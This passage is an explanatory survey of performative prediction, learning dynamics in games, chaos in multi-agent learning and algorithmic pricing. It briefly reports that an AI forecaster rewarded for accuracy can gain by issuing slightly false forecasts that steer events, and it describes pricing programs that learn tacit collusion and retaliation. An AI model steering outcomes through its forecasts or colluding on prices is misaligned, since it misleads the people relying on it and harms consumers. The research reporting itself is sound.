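The long-run average is predictable here, but no individual's forecast is reliable. With the rules split 60 to 40, a large share of them must be wrong about whether attendance will exceed 60, whether the bar is crowded or not. The split also requires people to differ, and Kets observes in *The Costs of Miscoordination* that any stationary state must involve lasting differences between them. Arthur left his readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. If they also kept score in the same way, they would all act on the same rule, and attendance would be either 0 or 100.

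A single forecaster can get a similar result by randomising. Suppose the traffic service announces 0.599 on a random 60 per cent of days and 0.6 on the rest, and drivers respond by filling the road on the 0.599 days and leaving it empty on the others. The average forecast and the average share are both almost exactly 0.6, but the forecast is wrong by about 0.4 on the full days and by 0.6 on the empty ones. The service could do better by announcing 0.599 every day. That forecast would always be too low, but only by about 0.4.

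Juan Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that such randomising works very generally, even when the response jumps and the forecaster does not know R. The forecaster runs a learning procedure designed to keep its average errors small against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. After *n* rounds, the forecaster makes each new forecast with a rule chosen at random from the *n* it has used. The average error of these new forecasts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √*n*, overall and within many kinds of subgroup.

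Perdomo gives an example that shows the result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose an event's probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower when the forecast is above 0.5. A forecaster who randomises between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average, but the forecasts will be about as informative as a coin toss, with a mean squared error of about 0.25. Forecasting 0 every time is slightly wrong, but it makes the event easy to predict, because the event then happens only 1 per cent of the time and the error is 0.01.

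### Retraining a model on its own effects

Forecasts now often come from trained models, which their owners update as new data arrive. Perdomo and three colleagues at Berkeley analysed this process in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the borrower more likely to default, and any default enters the data for the next version of the model.

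Let θ stand for the model's settings, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when the bank uses those settings. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case *z*. Retraining means choosing the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model helped to produce:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ(t))

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is a fixed point for a whole set of forecasts. Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities:

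- The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data respond to the model. If θ moves by a distance *d*, the distribution of data moves by at most ε*d*. The researchers measure this by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is *strongly convex* with constant γ if, as a function of θ, it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. The best settings are then unique, and small changes in the data cannot move them far.
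- The loss is *jointly smooth* with constant β if its slope with respect to θ changes by at most β times any change in θ, and by at most β times any change in the data.

The central theorem is that retraining two different models multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ ÷ γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining brings the models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. The factor is an upper limit on the loop gain, which was 1.268 for the booksellers.

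The three roads fit this scheme. If the traffic service measures its error by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the sensitivity ε is below 1. The gentle response has a sensitivity of 0.6 and converges, while the steeper one has a sensitivity of 1.5 and does not. The road that is either full or empty has no finite sensitivity, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can move every driver onto or off it.

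The condition is sufficient, but a system that breaks it may still settle. The researchers also showed that dropping any one of the three assumptions can keep retraining from ever converging. For instance, suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome *y* is εθ, and the loss is *y*θ. For any fixed *y* other than 0, the loss is a straight line in θ, so the best setting is at one end of the range. If θ starts slightly above 0, retraining moves it to −1, then to 1, then back to −1, however small ε is. Retraining reaches the stable setting, 0, only if it starts there.

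The theorem does not cover many real systems. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps are common wherever somebody acts once a prediction crosses a threshold, as when school counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a certain level. For neural networks, the loss is usually not convex in the settings, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the convexity assumption by defining sensitivity differently. The 2020 theorem also assumes unlimited data at each round. With finite samples, the guarantee requires ε to be below half of γ ÷ β, and the model only gets close to the stable point.

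A stable model need not be the best one. In an example from the 2020 paper, a coin's chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that for one kind of coin the chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ and the forecast is 0.5 + θ, where θ is the model's setting. The stable setting is θ = 0.25, where the forecast and the actual chance are both 75 per cent. The setting with the lowest average squared error is θ = 1/3, where the forecast is 83 per cent but the chance is only 77 per cent. The error is lower, at 0.1833 instead of 0.1875, because the coin lands heads more often and is therefore easier to predict.

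So a forecaster that aims only for accuracy can have a reason to make its forecast slightly false. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, studies this for an AI system that gives probabilities and can influence events by doing so. A stop gradient is an instruction in the training code to treat a quantity as a constant. Applying it to the outcome removes the reward for steering events, and training then leads towards forecasts that are fixed points.

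### Several forecasters at once

The 2020 framework has one forecaster, and it assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. A second forecaster that retrains breaks this assumption, because the distribution produced by using one model then also depends on which version of the other is running.

Suppose that, in the road example, two traffic services announce forecasts *x* and *y*, and the share of drivers on the road is 1.2 − 0.6*x* − 0.6*y*. If one service keeps its forecast fixed, the sensitivity to the other's forecast is 0.6, and that forecast converges. If both start at 0.5 and correct their forecasts every day, the forecasts move together, so their joint sensitivity is 1.2. The share goes from 0.6 to 0.48 to 0.624 to 0.451, moving further from the fixed point of about 0.545 each time. Either service would have passed a test in which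 the other's forecast was held fixed.

Whether the forecasts settle also depends on timing. If the services take turns, and each waits for the other's correction to take effect, both forecasts settle at the fixed point. If ten services of equal influence corrected at once, each would need a sensitivity below 0.1 to guarantee that the forecasts settle.

Few general guarantees exist for several forecasters when responses jump. Perdomo's 2025 paper mentions one exception, a proof by Wang and colleagues that retraining converges in a particular model of competing mortgage lenders. Other systems of learners may cycle or behave chaotically.

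### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

Drivers in these examples respond to a forecast in the same way every day. If Holmes and Moriarty repeated their chase every week, each would study the other's past choices and change how he responded. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some such games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict one another from their actions alone.

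Foster and Young use the game of matching pennies as their example. Each day players A and B both show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability, and both can predict that. Foster and Young replace the dollar with four treats: an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a Coke and a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

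Suppose B's past choices lead A to expect tails, so A is certain to show tails. If B is also good at predicting, B expects this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. If both players predict accurately, then, at least one of them must be choosing at random.

A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if the options are worth exactly the same. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127, B will choose at random only if B's liking for the four treats satisfies one exact equation. Tastes drawn from a continuous range satisfy that equation with probability zero. B could have formed only finitely many different predictions by that day, so the probability that B's tastes satisfy the equation for any of them is still zero.

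This simple version of the argument assumes that the players ignore the future. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, and their theorem holds for any prior beliefs and any way of learning from past play. It rests on these premises:

- One player's gain is the other's loss, apart from small adjustments to the payoffs, and every equilibrium of the unadjusted game gives each action some probability.
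- Chance draws the adjustments once, before play starts, from a continuous range. Each player sees only its own payoffs.
- Each player always chooses exactly the best course given its forecasts, and values later payoffs less than earlier ones.
- The players learn about one another only from the actions they observe.

If the adjustments are small enough, for almost every draw it is certain that at least one player's forecasts never become reliably accurate and that play does not come close to equilibrium. The result is weaker for games in general. If normally distributed adjustments are added to the payoffs of any finite game, this failure has a positive probability, which may be small.

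The theorem does not rule out predicting averages. In *fictitious play*, each player assumes the other will choose each action as often as in the past, and plays the best response. As Foster and Young point out, the long-run frequencies in matching pennies then approach the equilibrium, although the players may predict each other badly from day to day. An outside observer could therefore forecast the proportion of heads over a year, even if they could not forecast tomorrow's coin.

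The theorem also depends heavily on exact optimisation. Foster and Young's players choose the better option even if it is better by a billionth of a cent. The theorem does not cover a program that picks at random between nearly equal options, or players who can read each other's code.

### Beliefs that contain the truth

In 1993, before Foster and Young's work, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a more hopeful result. In their theorem, each player starts with beliefs about the strategies the others might use, updates those beliefs by the rules of probability, and responds as well as possible given them. If the beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict how the game will go.

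A standard calculation shows why a grain of truth is enough. Suppose a player gives the truth an initial probability of one in a million. Under the usual logarithmic score, its forecasts can do at most about 20 bits worse in total than those of somebody who knew the truth from the start. The player loses one bit each time it gives a 50 per cent chance to an action that is certain, so it can make that mistake fewer than 20 times, however long the game lasts.

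The theorem covers only what actually happens in the game, so a player can come to predict its opponent perfectly and still be wrong about how the opponent would respond to an untried move. This is a serious limitation when a planner is evaluating a new move.

In 1997 the economist John Nachbar argued that in games like matching pennies it is difficult to find any plausible set of beliefs that contains a grain of truth. Foster and Young illustrate his point with players who each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. These beliefs allow any probability from 0 to 1, but a player who holds them almost always finds one action slightly better and plays it for certain. That action is heads on some days and tails on others, depending on past play. So neither player is using a fixed probability, and each has ruled out the strategy the other is using.

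Having players consider more strategies does not easily solve the problem, because the best response to a wider set of strategies may be more complicated than anything in the set. For example, if players consider every strategy that a computer program could carry out, the best response to a mixture of them may be one that no program could carry out.

*Reflective oracles* are a way round this. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves query the oracle, such as whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than *p*. It must answer correctly if the probability is above or below *p*, but may answer at random if it is exactly *p*. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then does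 the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, so the random answer is allowed. Randomising removes the contradiction much as it did for Holmes and Moriarty.

With such an oracle, one can define a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. The players' beliefs then contain a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem can apply. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce, for each of the oracle's answers, a series of guesses that converges to it. The construction proceeds in ever finer stages, and the changes after stage *k* add up to less than 1 ÷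 2ᵏ.

Someone watching the program cannot in general tell whether its current guess is close to the final answer. The result shows that players with consistent beliefs about one another are possible in principle, and that a program can approximate them. It gives no useful limit on how long this takes and doesn't show that existing trading programs or AI agents have such beliefs.

Foster and Young's theorem still holds, because the two results concern different players. Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuous range, and almost every number in such a range has endless digits that no program could generate. The 2025 construction uses a list of strategies that programs with access to the oracle can carry out. When two options tie, the oracle's random answers can supply the probabilities that keep everyone's predictions consistent. Real programs store payoffs to a finite number of digits,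 so their options can tie exactly. But a program that breaks every tie in a fixed way lacks these random probabilities, and in matching pennies an opponent that predicted its choice would win every time.

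## Learning systems that may never settle

Most programs that learn do not reason about their opponents as Foster and Young's players do. They try actions and repeat those that have worked well, a method known as *reinforcement learning*. This is effective in fixed surroundings. But when several such programs interact, each one's surroundings include the others' habits, which change as they learn. When a program repeats an action because it worked well, the others can adjust to it so that it stops working.

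A program that learns alone has a single score to improve, and it can stop when that score can't go any higher. Several learners generally have no common score, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, so their adjustments are not guaranteed to end.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose programs A and B play rock-paper-scissors over and over. A win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing. Each program keeps a running total of what each move has earned, and plays moves with higher totals more often. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) showed that if such programs learn slowly and forget nothing, A's play follows the rule

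dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (payoff of move *i* − A's average payoff)

Here xᵢ is the probability that A plays move *i*, and the payoffs are averages over B's current play. If a move earns more than A's average, its probability grows at a percentage rate equal to the difference. B follows the same rule.

Suppose A starts by playing rock 50 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 25 per cent each, while B plays each move a third of the time. A's moves all earn zero on average, so A has no reason to change. B's paper earns 0.25 and its scissors −0.25, so B shifts towards paper. Rock is now A's worst move, so A plays it less. When A reaches roughly equal thirds, B still favours paper, so A keeps reducing rock to below a third. Scissors then becomes B's best move, and B shifts towards it.

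This never ends, as a short calculation shows. Each move beats one of the others and loses to another, so the payoffs of the three moves always add up to zero. The percentage growth rates of A's three probabilities therefore add up to −3 times A's average payoff, and B's add up to −3 times B's average payoff. Since A's gain is B's loss, all six rates add up to zero, and the product of the six probabilities never changes. It starts at 1/864. Both programs play equal thirds at the equilibrium, which would make the product 1/729, so they cannot reach it. They can't settle on a single move either, because the other moves would then have a probability of zero, making the product zero.

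In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) changed only the payoff for ties, so that one player receives a small amount ε from the other. Their example was two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. The audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both companies show the same kind of programme, the audience prefers one company's version.

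With ε at 0, every simulated path was regular. With ε at 0.25, three of the five reported starting points led to chaos, and with ε at 0.5, four did. Neighbouring starting points differed by only 0.01 in two of one player's probabilities. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can say in advance which kind will follow from an arbitrary starting point. Even on chaotic paths, the product of the six probabilities stays constant, so by that measure play remains equally far from equilibrium, although its path is unpredictable.

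People also fail to settle in this game. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) paired laboratory participants at random for repeated rounds and found persistent cycles in the group's choices.

Sato and colleagues conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners would end up either at equilibrium or in chaos, because a regular cycle would give an opponent a pattern to exploit. There is some evidence that foresight helps learners reach equilibrium. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports small games in which learning settled on an unstable equilibrium once one program looked enough steps ahead in another's learning.

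### How far ahead one can predict chaos

Suppose two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ apart. After time *t* the distance between them is typically about δe^(λt), where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which small differences grow. If λ is negative, small differences die away. If it is positive, the system is chaotic. A forecast with an initial error of δ stays within a tolerance Δ for a time of about

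T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The largest exponent that Sato and colleagues found at ε = 0.25 was 0.049. If a forecaster knows the players' probabilities to within 0.001 and can tolerate an error of 0.1, the forecast remains usable for ln(100) ÷ 0.049, or about 94 time units. Measurements a thousand times more precise extend this horizon to 235. From another starting point the exponent was only 0.0166, and the two horizons are 277 and 694.

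The number of rounds in a time unit depends on how fast the programs learn. If one extra point of payoff raises a move's relative weight by 1 per cent, a time unit is 100 rounds, and 94 units are about 9,400 rounds. Halving the speed of learning doubles the horizon in rounds.

But an outsider usually sees only the moves, not the probabilities behind them. Estimating a probability near one third to within about 0.05 takes about 90 rounds. Getting to within 0.001 takes more than 200,000 rounds, or over 2,000 time units, and the player will have changed its behaviour many times by then. With an error of 0.05, the forecast stays accurate to within 0.1 for only about 14 time units, even if the forecaster knows both learning rules exactly.

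The formula is only a rough guide. *Predictability* notes that the rate of growth varies along a path, and that the exponent strictly applies only to infinitesimal errors. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives the conventional limit as two or three times 1/λ, which here is 41 to 61 units. In that time an error grows about 7- to 20-fold.

### Games drawn at random

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) used randomly generated games to find out what is typical. Each of two players had 50 possible moves, and the payoffs for every pair of moves came from a normal distribution. A parameter Γ set the correlation between the players' payoffs. At Γ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss, and at Γ = 0, their payoffs are unrelated.

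The players learned by a rule that economists have fitted to people's behaviour in experiments. At each step a player updates a score Q for each move,

new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + payoff of move *i* against the opponent's current play

and then plays each move with probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). The parameter α is the rate of forgetting, and β is how strongly the player responds to differences in score.

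Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to games with more than two players. Together the two studies give this rough map:

| Players' payoffs | α large relative to β | α small relative to β |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (Γ below 0) | One fixed point | Mostly chaos |
| Nearly unrelated (Γ near 0) | One fixed point | Often cycles or chaos |
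| Aligned (Γ above 0) | One fixed point | One of several fixed points |

The ratio β/α matters because a move with a steady payoff of π ends up with a score of π/α, and so a weight of e^(βπ/α). If β/α is 1, a move whose payoff is one point higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If β/α is 10, it is about 22,000 times as likely. When β/α is low, players barely respond to payoffs, so they hardly disturb one another. Their learning settles, but possibly far from an equilibrium, because they still choose almost at random.

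Some of the chaos was high-dimensional, meaning that it involved so many independent directions of movement that Galla and Farmer regard it as effectively random. A player facing a simple cycle can look for a similar moment in the past and see what happened next. In high-dimensional chaos, close matches are too rare for this to work with any reasonable amount of data. One move's probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷² before the move became popular again, so the fact that a competitor has never done something is weak evidence that it never will.

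Payoffs also changed in bursts separated by calm periods, much as prices do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer suggest that such bursts may be a general property of complicated games. Market prices may behave this way for the same reason, but other mechanisms can also produce bursts, including the loops between trading programs on 6 May 2010.

Adding players made chaos more common. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, chaos appears only as α/β approaches zero, but with three or more players it appears over a whole range of values. Sanders and colleagues calculated that the range of settings with a single stable outcome shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. Their calculation assumes a very large number of moves. They compared it with simulations of small games but could not check it directly for large ones, because ten players with ten moves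 each already require 100 billion random payoffs.

### How far random games resemble real ones

In a random game every player affects every other, and the payoffs have no structure beyond one correlation, but many real participants deal with only a few others. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar learning rule on networks, with an exploration rate T that plays the part of α/β. One of its conditions guarantees that learning settles if T is greater than σ*d*/2, where *d* is the largest number of neighbours any player has and σ measures how far neighbours' interests coincide. In a ring, each player has two neighbours, so the condition is met when T exceeds σ, however many players there are. If 100 players all affect one another directly, the condition requires T to exceed 49.5σ.

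Very small games also settle more often than the large random ones. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) sorts all games with two players and two moves each into three classes. Learning readily settles in the first two, where one player has a move that is always better or the players gain by coordinating. In the third, which includes games like matching pennies, learning can cycle or become chaotic, but only if the players adapt quickly. Two of the 16 possible payoff orderings fall in this third class, so if payoffs are random and independent, one in eight of these small games can fail to settle.

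Randomness in learning can prevent exact convergence even in well-behaved games. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that face persistent noise. In strongly monotone games, where the players' incentives jointly pull them back towards equilibrium, play may move away from equilibrium infinitely often, but it always returns and spends most of its time nearby. A reviewer could then reasonably forecast a range of joint behaviour. Without strong monotonicity, these guarantees can fail.

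### Two roads and large steps

Some chaos comes from learners that change too much at once. Suppose drivers choose each day between two identical roads, and the delay on each is proportional to its traffic. An even split is both the equilibrium and the best outcome for everyone. The drivers use *multiplicative weights*, a standard learning rule that shifts probability towards the road with less delay. If *x* is the share of drivers on the first road today, tomorrow's share is

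x ÷ (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − 1/2)))

The number *a* grows with the drivers' learning rate, the number of drivers and the steepness of the delays. A small departure from the even split changes by a factor of about 1 − *a*/4 each day, so the split is stable only if *a* is below 8. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proved that traffic ends up swinging between two values when *a* is above 8.

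| a | Daily multiplier near the even split | First road's share in the long run | Average share | Average delay, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −1.5 | 0.855, then 0.145 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 20 | −4 | 0.993, then 0.007 | 0.5 | 1.97 |

Learning more slowly solves the problem in this game, but to choose a slow enough rate, each driver would need to know roughly how large the whole system is. If traffic doubles and nobody changes their learning rule, *a* doubles, so a rule that passed its test at *a* = 5 fails at *a* = 10.

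If the roads differ, fast learning can lead to chaos, and two ways of making the drivers more realistic do not remove it. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025), drivers started with different habits and learned at different speeds. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023), the learning rate changed with experience. It was higher when the roads had been about equally good on average, and lower when one had been clearly better.

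Both groups proved *Li–Yorke chaos*, which means that uncountably many starting points have paths that, taken in pairs, repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. This doesn't show that chaos is typical, because a randomly chosen starting point may almost never be one of them. Piliouras and colleagues point out that paths from nearly all other starting points may approach one or a few regular cycles.

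Large steps don't explain all the chaos either. Sato and colleagues found chaos in rock-paper-scissors in the limit of infinitely small steps, and Sanders and colleagues used the same kind of limit for their calculation.

### Whether any rule could always settle

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no learning rule of a certain broad kind settles in every game. The proof covers rules that are deterministic and continuous, and that leave players where they are at any equilibrium. Settling here means that some measure of distance from equilibrium always falls until the players reach one, and that this measure is the same throughout any connected group of equilibria.

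The counterexample is a game with three moves for each player, whose equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all possible strategies has no holes. A learning rule that always led to an equilibrium would have to shrink this whole space onto the loop while keeping every point of the loop fixed. That is impossible for the same reason that a rubber sheet can't be pressed onto its own fixed rim without tearing.

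Almost all games of this kind have separate equilibria, and loops of equilibria arise only by numerical coincidence. Milionis and colleagues show that when equilibria are separate, players can converge by following a rule that takes them straight to one chosen equilibrium. But someone has to find that equilibrium first, which can take impractically long in large games. The impossibility theorem also does not cover random rules. Players who jump at random eventually land near an equilibrium, though this can take exponentially long.

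In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue that the real obstacle to learning an equilibrium is computation. No known learning rule is both quick to compute at every step and certain to reach equilibrium in every game. They conjecture that no such rule exists unless finding equilibria is easy, which most computer scientists doubt. They have proved the conjecture only for particular families of rules.

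Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found a loop in a game where each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. The loop survives small changes to the payoffs if the learners aim for points sufficiently close to a local equilibrium, where no player gains, to first order, from a small change to their own numbers. Learning rules that head for a single chosen point still escape the loop.

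If learning in a simulation has not settled after a million rounds, a reviewer still doesn't know whether it will settle later. According to *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022), in some games no general procedure can decide whether the players' path will ever reach a given set of outcomes.

### What averages can bound

Averages are often much easier to predict than day-to-day changes. In the table of the two roads, the average share is 0.5 in every row. Bielawski and colleagues proved that average traffic also approaches its equilibrium value when the roads differ and daily traffic is chaotic. Arthur had seen a similar regularity in his simulated bar. But the average delay still rises, because crowded days add more delay than empty days remove. When *a* is 10, a driver who always stayed on one road would have an average delay of 1.00, while those who keep switching have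 1.50.

A learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action, chosen with hindsight and played in every round. A *no-regret* learner has average regret per round that falls to zero over time. Multiplicative weights has this property if the steps are small enough. With *m* actions, losses between 0 and 1, and a step size suited to a run of *n* rounds, a standard result limits total expected regret to √(*n* ln(*m*) ÷ 2). With 50 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 140 in total, or 0.014 a round. The learner must be able to see after each round what loss every action would have produced. The guarantee holds whatever the other participants do, even if they never settle.

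In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a no-regret learner therefore earns on average at least its equilibrium payoff minus its average regret. If all participants are no-regret learners, one can sometimes also bound their total cost. Suppose users share roads or servers, and the cost of using each road or server is a nonnegative constant plus a nonnegative multiple of its number of users. Let C be the average total cost, C* the lowest possible total cost, and R the sum of everyone's average regret.

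1. On average, each user pays at most what it would have paid by always playing its part in the best arrangement, plus its own regret.
2. For costs of this form, those hypothetical payments add up to at most (5/3)C* + (1/3)C.
3. So C is at most (5/3)C* + (1/3)C + R, which rearranges to C ≤ 2.5C* + 1.5R.

A reviewer who knows that the other planners are no-regret learners can thus say that, over a long run, the cost of congestion will be at most about two and a half times the ideal. But Piliouras and colleagues show that no such limit exists if the constants in the cost formulas may be negative, even when every actual cost is positive.

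Regret also treats the other participants' actions as fixed. Suppose two programs share a data link, and each can either take turns or flood the link. Flooding is better for each program whatever the other does, but both do better when both take turns than when both flood. Suppose also that the second program copies the first one's last action. If the first always floods, it has no regret, because flooding was its best reply to what the second did. But if it had taken turns, the second would have done the same, and both would have been better off. Low regret is therefore poor evidence for a plan whose main effect is on how others respond.

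Learners with low regret can still follow irregular paths. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021) shows that learners can imitate essentially any pattern of motion while their average regret goes to zero. The regret bound of 140 over 10,000 rounds also allows 140 consecutive rounds at the maximum loss while the best action has zero loss, so a trader that would go bankrupt after 50 such rounds could not rely on it.

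## Pricing and trading systems that reach collusive outcomes without instruction

Two sellers of similar products are in much the same position as the two programs that share a data link. Each gains by undercutting a rival whose price is high, but both earn less once both have cut their prices. A *supracompetitive price* is one above the level that independent one-shot competition would produce. In many experiments, pricing programs have reached such prices without being told to, and a few studies suggest that this also happens in real markets.

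### Why sellers undercut, and what could stop them

Suppose that two sellers have no costs, and that a seller charging *p* while its rival charges *r* sells this many units a day:

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r

The numbers come from *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021). The seller's daily profit is *p* times this quantity, and it is highest when *p* = (0.48 + 0.6*r*) ÷ 1.8. If both sellers price this way, they end up at 0.40, the competitive price. A single owner charging the same price for both products would earn *p*(0.48 − 0.3*p*) on each, which is highest at a price of 0.80.

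| | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Both charge the joint-profit price | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| One undercuts | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.256 | 0.064 |

When both sellers charge 0.80, either can raise its profit by a third by cutting its price to 0.53. The rival's best reply is then 0.44, the first seller's next price is 0.41, and so on down to 0.40. Each reply closes two thirds of the remaining gap to 0.40, so the loop gain over a full round is 1/9. Sellers who keep choosing the best reply to each other's current price therefore soon reach the competitive price.

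Sellers may not undercut each other if they expect retaliation. Suppose each seller charges 0.80 until the other undercuts, and 0.40 forever after. Let δ be what a profit of 1 tomorrow is worth today. A seller that undercuts gains 0.064 once and then loses 0.048 a day, losses worth 0.048δ ÷ (1 − δ) today. Undercutting doesn't pay if δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. If the rival takes two days to notice, the seller gets two days of extra profit, and δ must be at least the square root of 4/7, about 0.76, to deter undercutting.

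This is *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement because of how each expects the others to respond. Most real sellers are patient enough for it. A seller who values next year's profit 10 per cent less than this year's has a daily discount factor δ of about 0.9997. But the calculation shows only that the threat works if both sellers adopt it, and two programs that start with no knowledge of the market might never do so.

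### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would. They used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation. The action was one of 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period, so each table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates the entry for what it has just done:

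new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets the weight of new experience. The last term accounts for retaliation. If price cuts tend to lead to situations in which the rival also charges little, those situations have low entries, which lowers the entry for cutting the price. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest entry.

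On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit, the programs ended up between 0.70 and 0.90 on average across 10,000 combinations of learning settings. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. With three or four sellers, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

Profits were much lower when punishment was impossible or a weak deterrent. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, earned little more than competitive profits. When δ was 0.35 instead of 0.95, so that future losses counted for much less, the profit index dropped from above 0.8 to 0.16.

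A practical objection is that the learning takes too long. At the midpoint of the grid, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. That is 97 years if a seller changes its price every hour, and about 590 days if it does so every minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, but note that they chose programs that learned slowly and explored widely, and that prices started to rise much earlier. Still, few markets would stay the same for long enough, and a firm would lose money while its program tried prices at random. In their 2025 survey, Bichler and colleagues add that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning much for pricing.

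### Programs that ignore their rivals

Hansen and his co-authors found that prices can also rise when the programs don't monitor each other. Their sellers use a *bandit algorithm*, a standard method for choosing among options of unknown value. This version, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", charges the price with the highest index, which is the average profit at that price so far plus a bonus that is larger for prices it has seldom tried. The program is designed as if its owner were a monopolist, with profit depending only on its own price and on chance. Hansen and his co-authors explain in an online appendix that such a seller cannot distinguish the effect of a rival's price from random noise in demand.

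Suppose both programs happen to charge the same price each day, sometimes 0.70 and sometimes 0.80. Each records a profit of 0.189 at the lower price and 0.192 at the higher one, so 0.80 looks better. A seller that charged 0.70 while its rival charged 0.80 would have earned 0.231, but neither program has a record of this because the two prices have always changed together.

The size of the error depends on how closely the experiments coincide. Suppose that whenever a seller's price is one cent higher, its rival's price is on average ρ cents higher. The seller then estimates that raising its price costs it 0.9 − 0.6ρ units of sales per dollar, when the true figure is 0.9. It stops changing its price when the quantity it sells equals this estimated slope times the price. At a common price *p* each seller sells 0.48 − 0.3*p*, so prices come to rest at

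p = 0.48 ÷ (1.2 − 0.6ρ)

| ρ | Resting price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

Independent experiments lead to the competitive price and perfectly matched ones to the price a monopolist would choose.

The researchers proved that separate programs can experiment perfectly in step. Their theorem covers two sellers using UCB with two possible prices and no noise in demand. Each program tries both prices once in the first two periods. If they start with the same price, each gets one result for "both high" and one for "both low". If they start with different prices, each gets one poor result from charging the high price alone and one good result from charging the low price alone. In both cases the two programs have identical records and follow the same rule, so they choose the same price in the third period and every later one. Each then compares the profit when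 both charge the high price with the profit when both charge the low one, and the share of periods at the low price falls towards zero.

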